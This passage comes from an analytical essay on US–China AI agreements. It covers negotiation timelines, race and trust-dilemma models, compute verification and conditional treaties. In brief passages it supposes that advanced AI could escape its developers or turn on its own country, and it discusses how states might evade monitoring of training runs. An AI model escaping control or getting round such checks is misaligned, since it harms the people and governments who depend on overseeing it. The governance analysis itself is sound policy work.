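A short timeline makes the collapse of an agreement more dangerous. If governments stop just before AI can improve itself and the deal later breaks down, they resume from that point, probably with far more computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, a year of progress could take about five weeks. The scenario therefore includes ways to destroy the new data centers.

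*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also gives about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force governments to respond. It still puts the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-run Plan A and 20% with no slowdown. Kokotajlo is less optimistic and sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Estimates like these explain why people with short timelines would work for a deal they consider improbable and fragile.

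### Critics of the politics

Friedman thinks the scenario is wrong to assume that a shared fear would lead both sides to accept a bargain. Plan A attracts China by giving it American research and time for its companies to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China down. Inspections would not make either deal more attractive, because they only show whether a country is keeping its promises.

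Several people Zvi quotes make a similar point. One thinks China would accept equality with the United States in AI but never a treaty that made it permanently second. Zvi agrees that, if so, there may be no terms both governments would accept, since even a wise American government would want a lot in exchange for its lead.

Friedman also objects to the idea that governments will accept an agreement once they understand the danger. Chinese leaders might understand it and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. If so, a short timeline would not help much, because more fear would not change what they want. An American president would have to deal with Congress, the courts and the private owners of the data centers. In the scenario, resolving all this and building a worldwide inspection system takes about three years, although its authors judge that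 much of the technical work hasn't started or isn't on track.

A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China, since most of them see the two as separate subjects. The reader added that a candidate who wanted to look tough on AI companies could promise to take them over. This is a good objection to how the scenario depicts the election campaign. A short timeline might make AI the biggest issue in American politics without making an international agreement the most popular response.

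The main defense of the scenario is that it wasn't meant to predict American politics. Alexander explains that it assumes a wise United States and that only other countries have to behave realistically. He borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in a crisis and favors whoever already has a plausible plan. Kokotajlo similarly thinks it is good to recommend the right policy even to people who probably won't listen.

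This is a reasonable defense of the document but not of the odds, and the authors seem to know this, since the odds they give are low. Zvi adds that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them, and that few people in January 2020 would have predicted that spring's lockdowns and cash payments. Governments did move very quickly then, but each acted mainly on its own territory, and the international pandemic treaty took more than five years.

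Kokotajlo has accepted part of the criticism. He told Lawfare that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, and he now thinks this may have been a mistake. He thinks the United States would be more likely to get a deal if it regulated its own companies first, because there is domestic demand for regulation whatever China does. Another of his reasons, according to 80,000 Hours, is that Chinese companies build on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He also thinks Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the plan, may be right that talk of a race with China does harm. Ngo thinks nobody wins such a race if whoever finishes first loses control of the AI.

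### The temptation to race

Many people draw the opposite conclusion from short timelines. Anthropic has argued that transformative AI may be close, which makes it more urgent to stop China from evading chip controls and copying American models. It thinks that if the United States and its allies act now, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this lead would also help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also among those who called for a slowdown in September, so a belief in short timelines can lead the same company to support both a slowdown and efforts to stay ahead of China.

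Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject limits outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They point out that the United States and China are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a country's power. Someone who accepts this will find that power harder to give up if they expect it in two years rather than twenty.

The best-known model of this temptation is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Carl Shulman of MIRI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the care the winner took. If it isn't safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

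A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's skill, a leader that takes too much care gives the team behind it a reason to cut corners and overtake. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and takes care *s*. The follower can win only by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*, which gives it a chance of just under *s* − *d* of winning safely. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has nothing to gain by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader sets its care at 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, that chance rises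 to 70%.

The model doesn't include time, so it bears on timelines only indirectly. If governments think the first country to get powerful AI will dominate forever, a short timeline makes that outcome feel real and probably increases enmity. Governments may also learn more about each other's progress as powerful AI gets closer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that such knowledge makes the race more dangerous on average, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut corners on safety.

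The same model can be extended beyond the original paper to show when two rivals would accept a guaranteed tie like the one in *AI 2040*. If both promise to take full care and have equal chances of winning, each can expect a payoff of 0.5 at an enmity of 1. In a race with a lead of 0.3, the leader could expect only 0.3 and the follower nothing, so both should prefer the tie. With a lead of 0.6, the leader would expect 0.6 from racing and would refuse the tie.

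So a tie is possible when the lead is small, which is also when a race would be most dangerous. If transformative AI is very close, the gap when it arrives will be roughly as small as today's, which favors a deal. On a longer timeline, the gap could grow or disappear. The one- or two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for would make an unregulated race safer in this model, but it would also make the United States less willing to accept a tie.

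### Why the dangers might favor cooperation

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason given for the United States to race to superintelligence, the overwhelming power it would give its owner, is also a reason not to race. That much power would make a race dangerous for the winner as well as the loser. A rival about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first, the system could escape its developers, and whoever controlled it could overturn democracy at home.

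Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather cooperate if it is confident that the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

Suppose, using invented values, that each government gets 10 if both hold back, 6 if it races alone, 3 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Holding back is the better choice if there is at least a 43% chance that the rival will do the same. If leaders become more afraid of losing control of AI and the value of racing alone falls from 6 to 3, a 30% chance is enough. But if they think that winning alone is worth 12, racing is better however likely the rival is to hold back.

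Short timelines could make leaders more or less willing to reach an agreement, depending on whether they believe they could control the AI they built. Kokotajlo thinks this is the main difference from nuclear weapons. In the same 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he says a country's own bombs are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks its own AI would probably turn on it under current conditions. If leaders came to share that view, a nearby superintelligence would look less attractive to them. Katzke and Futerman's argument about what governments should want is convincing, but it depends on leaders accepting the danger to themselves as readily as the promise of power.

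Even frightened governments might cheat on an agreement. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that fear affects only how strict a limit the two countries choose, and that each could still gain an advantage by secretly going slightly beyond it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating. Both would probably accept that inspections help, but inspections take time to build trust.

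Suppose a government thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival will keep a promise to hold back, and that an inspection catches cheating half the time. After one clean inspection, its confidence rises to 40%, still short of the 43% it needs in the example above. After a second, it reaches 57%. Friedman would start similarly, with limited inspections of declared civilian data centers and narrow promises that either side could reverse. That is probably the more realistic route to an agreement, but with one inspection a year, the second would not be complete until about 2029. A government that expected superintelligence in 2028 would have to decide before the second inspection was complete.

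## Could an agreement be signed before AI gives one side a decisive advantage?

It could, but the odds are poor if governments wait until AI frightens them and then negotiate at the usual speed. Oliver Guest's 2023 estimates imply that the United States and China have about a 10% chance of signing a strict agreement in time if decisive capabilities arrive three years after governments become frightened. The chance rises to about 33% if the gap is six years.

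### From alarm to serious talks

Guest's model concerns CHARTS ("Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards"), an agreement whose members would ban risky training runs, require inspections and keep AI chips away from non-member countries. These terms are demanding, so a milder substantive agreement might come sooner.

The model begins at a risk awareness moment, when alarm about AI makes drastic measures possible. Guest preferred this idea to that of a warning shot partly because concern can also build up gradually. Such a moment may never come, because AI could advance too fast for the public to change its mind.

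Guest assumed that policy elites and the general public in both countries had reached this point. Alarm in one country might be enough, but Guest expected it to spread. If American policy elites had an awareness moment, Guest was about 70% confident that Chinese policy elites would have one within a year.

The other assumption is a strong advocacy effort, with at least ten people of middling seniority working full-time, mainly on this agreement, and a movement willing to lose some credibility. Guest's benchmark for that loss was *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film about killer drones that some American officials reportedly found sensationalist. Several groups now campaign for limits on AI, so this assumption is more plausible than it was in 2023.

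Given all this, Guest estimated a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what to ask of China, and a 70% chance that, if they did, serious negotiations with China would follow. The chance of both is therefore 42%, which Guest rounded to 40%.

"Serious" means that both sides negotiate in good faith and want an agreement enough that they would eventually reach one, unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first. So the 40% is the chance of an agreement if time were unlimited. In the other 60% of cases, at least one government stays unwilling even though its elites and public are alarmed.

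Neither percentage comes from data. Guest looked for a record of how often governments conclude the agreements they propose, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good one. Fear of AI raised the 60% estimate, while distrust of China, the cost of limits and the wish to remain free to act lowered it. For the 70% estimate, the main worry was that the two sides would not agree on inspections.

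### How long negotiations take

To estimate the time from alarm to signature, Guest started with five *reference classes*, which are sets of similar past cases.

| Past agreements | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
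| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| The subset of those on security that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 0.34 + 0.78 + 1.88 + 0.58 + 0.96, or 4.54 years, which matches Guest's figure of 4.5.

The inspection agreements account for two-fifths of that average despite having only a fifth of the weight. They are the deals that countries without nuclear weapons made with the International Atomic Energy Agency after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Guest measured them from the day a country joined until its deal took effect, whereas the times for the other classes end at signature. Many of these countries had no plans for a bomb and little reason to hurry. Without this class, the average falls to 3.3 years. But there is a case for keeping it, because CHARTS would require countries to let inspectors in, and this is the only class made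 up entirely of agreements to do that.

Other features of the data make negotiations look quicker than they are. Durations are measured from the first formal talks or the first written proposal, so they exclude earlier work behind the scenes. The classes also contain only agreements that governments eventually signed. Talks that collapsed after fifteen years don't appear, although some might eventually have succeeded.

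Guest then adjusted for what is different about AI. The largest adjustment was for fear, which should make leaders negotiate faster than they did in most of the past cases, though they might also stall while they learn which limits work. Language models might speed up the talks by finding compromises, and advance preparation might help a little. Guest also adjusted toward slower talks because AI is somewhat harder to check than missiles and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Counting from the awareness moment instead of the first meeting adds a few months.

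The result was about four years, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between two and eight years. The adjustments together took only half a year off the historical average, so the forecast depends mostly on how closely the past cases resemble this one.

### The race between signature and capabilities

Guest pointed out that these figures don't show whether an agreement would come in time. That also depends on how likely an awareness moment is to come before the point of no return, how long the gap between the two is, and how dangerous the world is during the talks. Guest didn't estimate any of these. The illustrative calculation below takes into account only the gap.

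Guest imagined the time to signature as roughly *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Taking half as long as the median is then as likely as taking twice as long, which fits a median of four years and a range of two to eight. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2 / 1.645, or about 0.42. The chance of a signature within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/4) / 0.42), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For three years, this is Φ(−0.68), or about 25%. Multiplying by the 40% chance of serious talks gives a 10% chance of a signature within three years.

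| Years from awareness moment to decisive capabilities | Signed first, if talks are serious | Signed first, including the 40% | The same, with a one-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 38% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% | 40% |

If gaps of two, three, four and six years are equally likely, the overall chance is about 16%. All these figures assume that the awareness moments happen and that advocates push hard. If the awareness moments have only a 50% chance of happening before AI becomes decisive, every figure in the last two columns halves.

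The last column keeps the same relative spread but assumes that signing typically takes one year, with a 90% range of six months to two years. With two years available, faster talks raise the chance of signing in time from 2% to 38%. With six years available, they raise it only from 33% to 40%, because by then the main obstacle is unwillingness to sign. Speed therefore matters most if AI becomes decisive soon after governments become alarmed. If the gap is longer, it matters more whether the US and China want a deal.

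It is unclear whether the clock in Guest's model has started. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face clearly affected some company leaders. According to Axios, Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But in Guest's model, the clock starts only when policy elites and the public are alarmed, and President Trump still opposes strong regulation. If the break-in did start the clock, the median date for a signature would be July 2030, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers.

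### Is one year realistic?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led to relatively quick cooperation, even between rivals. The nuclear test ban followed the missile crisis within nine months, but diplomats had been working on it for years. Seventeen days after the 11 September attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to cut off money for terrorists. The order was binding, but it didn't require the great powers to give up anything they valued.

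The Washington Naval Treaty is a better precedent, because it limited the most prized weapons of its day. The conference opened on 12 November 1921 with an American speech that proposed which battleships each navy should scrap. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty twelve weeks later. No recent disaster had frightened them into signing, but they all wanted to save money. They didn't need inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

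The New START treaty shows that a verified nuclear agreement can also come quickly. The American and Russian presidents agreed to negotiate it in April 2009 and signed it in April 2010. But the first START treaty, on which it built, had taken nine years to negotiate. By 2009 the two countries had spent fifteen years inspecting each other's missiles and already knew what to count and how to count it.

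Informal deals can be faster still. On 27 September 1991, with the Soviet Union falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side had to negotiate a text or let inspectors in. American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises, and without inspections they had no agreed way to settle the matter.

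These cases make a one-year median believable for a simple limit that each side can check from outside, or for a strict agreement between countries that already have a working inspection system. The United States and China have no such system for AI, so for something like CHARTS, four years seems more accurate than one.

### What the model leaves out

Guest thought it at least 40% likely that a CHARTS agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty. All five reference classes contain only formal agreements, so they may overstate how long a first working limit would take. Two presidents could jointly announce a cap on training runs and leave the legal text for later. That would probably be the best hope if the gap were only a year or two, although a successor could cancel the cap just as quickly.

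An agreement's limits may also take effect some time after it is signed. Guest estimated a 70% chance that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it. The exception would be if governments refused to start without rigorous checks and those checks were slow to build.

That exception now looks quite likely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count computations, and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years to reach enough chips. If work began only at the awareness moment, it would take five and a half to eight years,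 longer than the negotiations.

Today's tools are cruder. Cloud companies' billing records show who rents large numbers of chips, and electricity meters can reveal a big data center but not what it is computing. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who are.

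A catastrophe could happen during the talks. If the chance of one is 5% each year, the risk over four years of negotiation is 19%. Guest suggested that countries might follow the proposed limits during the talks to show good faith. If this halved the yearly risk, the total would fall to about 10%. But companies might rush to finish their largest training runs before a ban, which would increase the risk.

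Delay also makes an agreement harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If talks took four years, a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 1,200 at the end. If they took eight years, the slow end of Guest's range, it would need about 15, and MIRI's draft wouldn't register clusters of fewer than 16 chips. The trend may not continue that long, but a limit that negotiators choose at the start could be badly out of date when they sign.

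The length of the gap and the speed of the talks are probably also related. An alarm caused by very capable AI would probably come late and leave little time, though it might also make leaders hurry. An alarm over something less advanced would leave more time but create less urgency. The table treats the two as unrelated, so it could be wrong in either direction.

The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody will know how long the gap is. A decisive capability might exist inside one company for months before a rival government hears of it, and even then experts might disagree about whether it was decisive. MIRI notes that researchers have no reliable way to predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. Negotiators therefore wouldn't know their deadline, and they could sign an agreement after it had passed.

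### Agreeing in stages

Governments could save time by doing some of the work before the alarm. MIRI's draft includes a hypothetical path in six stages. In the first, the two leaders jointly rule out certain uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. In the second, the governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most dangerous systems, and tell each other before starting very large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth, the full agreement takes effect. The last two cover the research needed to build superintelligence safely and then its use.

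By this measure, Washington and Beijing have done small parts of the first two stages. They have an incident channel, an official dialogue and a vague promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. They don't exchange confidential reports or announce training runs to each other. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next step, since neither side would have to stop anything. It would arguably count as monitoring AI development, so some forecasting questions might resolve "yes" because of it long before any limit on development exists.

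The two START treaties are good evidence for this approach, because the second could reuse the first's definitions and inspection routines. Suppose preparation cut the median time from alarm to signature from four years to two. With a three-year gap, the illustrative chance of signing first would rise from 10% to 33%. Starting the same sequence only after the alarm would save no time, and could add some if each stage needed its own talks.

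A *framework convention* is a legal version of the same idea. Governments first sign a treaty with general duties and then add protocols with specific ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals of this kind. Framework conventions have a mixed record on speed. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the ozone convention it built on. The Kyoto Protocol came five years after the 1992 climate convention and took over seven more years to enter into force.

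According to Scholefield and colleagues, the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos suggest that an AI convention should list its likely protocols from the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. That would make it harder for governments to sign a broad promise and then forget about it, but it wouldn't force them to finish the protocols on time. A government that wanted to delay could cite its signing of the convention as proof that it was already acting.

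### Building the checks early

Developing and testing ways to monitor computing power was the most promising advance work Guest considered. It doesn't need an awareness moment, because governments can pay for research without accepting any limits. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked for this kind of preparation, and its signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

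Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Any one of the six could work on its own if governments fully developed it.

The methods that depend on people need little preparation, so a hurried agreement would have to rely on them. An engineer who knows about a secret training run can report it without any new technology, but a government could make that less likely by choosing a small, loyal team. The technical methods would eventually be harder to evade, but for now Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them.

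Progress on verification technology has been slow compared with the time that may be left. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. They also listed work that had to start early, including data centers that both sides trust and better protection against model theft. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed a different device, still a schematic design, that would sit on a data center's connection to the outside world and record the traffic for later checks.

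Inspectors could start sooner. MIRI's draft has them monitoring every cluster with the equivalent of more than 10,000 high-end Nvidia H100 chips on the first day, every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth day, and every cluster above 100 by the hundredth. This is more plausible than it sounds, because most AI chips are in a fairly small number of very large buildings. But the schedule assumes that governments have already found the big clusters, trained inspectors and prepared secure sites for chips from the smaller ones. Without that work, the monitoring planned for the first day could easily take up to a year to begin.

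The cost of checking may also determine how long an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because most of its progress had come from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause and double their computing power every six months, so after two years a secret project could catch up in less than six months.

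The leader then has less time to discover cheating and respond, so it needs more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would have a reason to begin. Joint safety research would extend the original 19 months to about 25.

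The exact months mean little because the inputs are assumptions. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it matters for *AI 2040*, whose pause lasts five years. Even if monitoring used half the resources, the agreement in Gan's example would last only a little over half that long. Less resource-intensive monitoring would make an agreement easier to reach and help it last longer. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might reveal, so the true burden on governments is probably higher.

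### Signing now, binding later

Governments could also sign a treaty before they are willing to accept its limits, if the limits apply only once AI becomes dangerous enough. In November 2024, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Their national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, would decide when AI had reached that point.

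A government that thinks the danger is decades away gives up little by signing, while one that thinks it is close gets a commitment that would otherwise have to wait for an awareness moment. This could be the quickest way to get an agreement signed, because people who disagree about timelines can support the same text.

The 2025 version by Scholefield and colleagues would require more from the start. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would undergo audits during development, some by public institutes with access to its inner workings. Auditors would also examine the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause its development. Only the pause is conditional, so this version would count as a substantive agreement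 as soon as it took effect. It would probably take longer to negotiate than a bare promise.

The time a conditional treaty saves must be weighed against the chance that its trigger fails. Suppose, again as an illustration, that governments willing to negotiate seriously could sign a conditional treaty in a median of two years instead of four. If decisive capabilities were three years away, they would have an 83% chance of signing in time, compared with 25% for an ordinary treaty. But the conditional treaty helps only if somebody triggers it in time and both countries obey. If there is a 40% chance of that, the treaty's overall chance of working is 33%. If the chance is below about 30%, the ordinary treaty is more likely to work.

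Testers might not notice when AI becomes dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as immature. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's AI institute has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe. Barten suggested letting developers continue if they could show that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% a year, the level people accept for nuclear reactors. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. Reactor engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but AI has no equivalent yet.

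Tests can also be too sensitive. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably no help with a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti would work backward from the evidence that would persuade policymakers. One hypothetical example is a controlled trial of whether AI helps untrained people make such a weapon. Either government would find a result like that hard to dismiss, but the trial would take time and cover only one danger.

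MIRI objects to waiting at all. A limit on training has to take effect before anybody trains a dangerous model. Once the model exists, governments also have to control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Waiting also lets AI chips spread to more places and gives governments more time to build secret data centers. A trigger set well below the danger level would reduce these problems, but the limits would take effect sooner, which would make the treaty somewhat harder to sign.

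Even a trigger that works could lead to a dispute. Scholefield and colleagues note that safety institutes may be able to test the most sensitive parts of a model only if it comes from their own country, so each country would have to accept the other's results. Beijing would rely on an American institute to announce that an American company had set off the trigger, and Washington would rely on a Chinese institute to do the same for a Chinese company. The country that was ahead would have more to lose from such an announcement.

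Finke finds a similar problem with rules for ending an agreement. Conditions that capture the real danger well are usually hard to verify. Governments could leave the decision to a council of experts, but governments might reject the council's verdict if they weigh unemployment, war and loss of control differently. The amount of computation used in training is much easier to measure, but the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for regulating models anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

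The Iran nuclear deal shows how a trigger can be disputed. The deal let a participant restore UN sanctions by declaring that Iran had seriously broken its promises. In 2020 the United States tried to do this two years after leaving the deal, and almost every other member of the Security Council answered that it no longer had the right. When Britain, France and Germany did so in 2025, Russia and China rejected the result as void. Both disputes were about who could use the trigger and how, as well as about what Iran had done.

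A fixed start date would be much harder to dispute. Finke considers fixed time limits for ending an agreement, and governments could also use them to start one. The United States and China could sign a cap on training that begins on a set day unless both agree to postpone it. But they would have to guess the right day. If they chose January 2030 and decisive capabilities arrived in 2028, the cap would start too late even though they had signed it in time.
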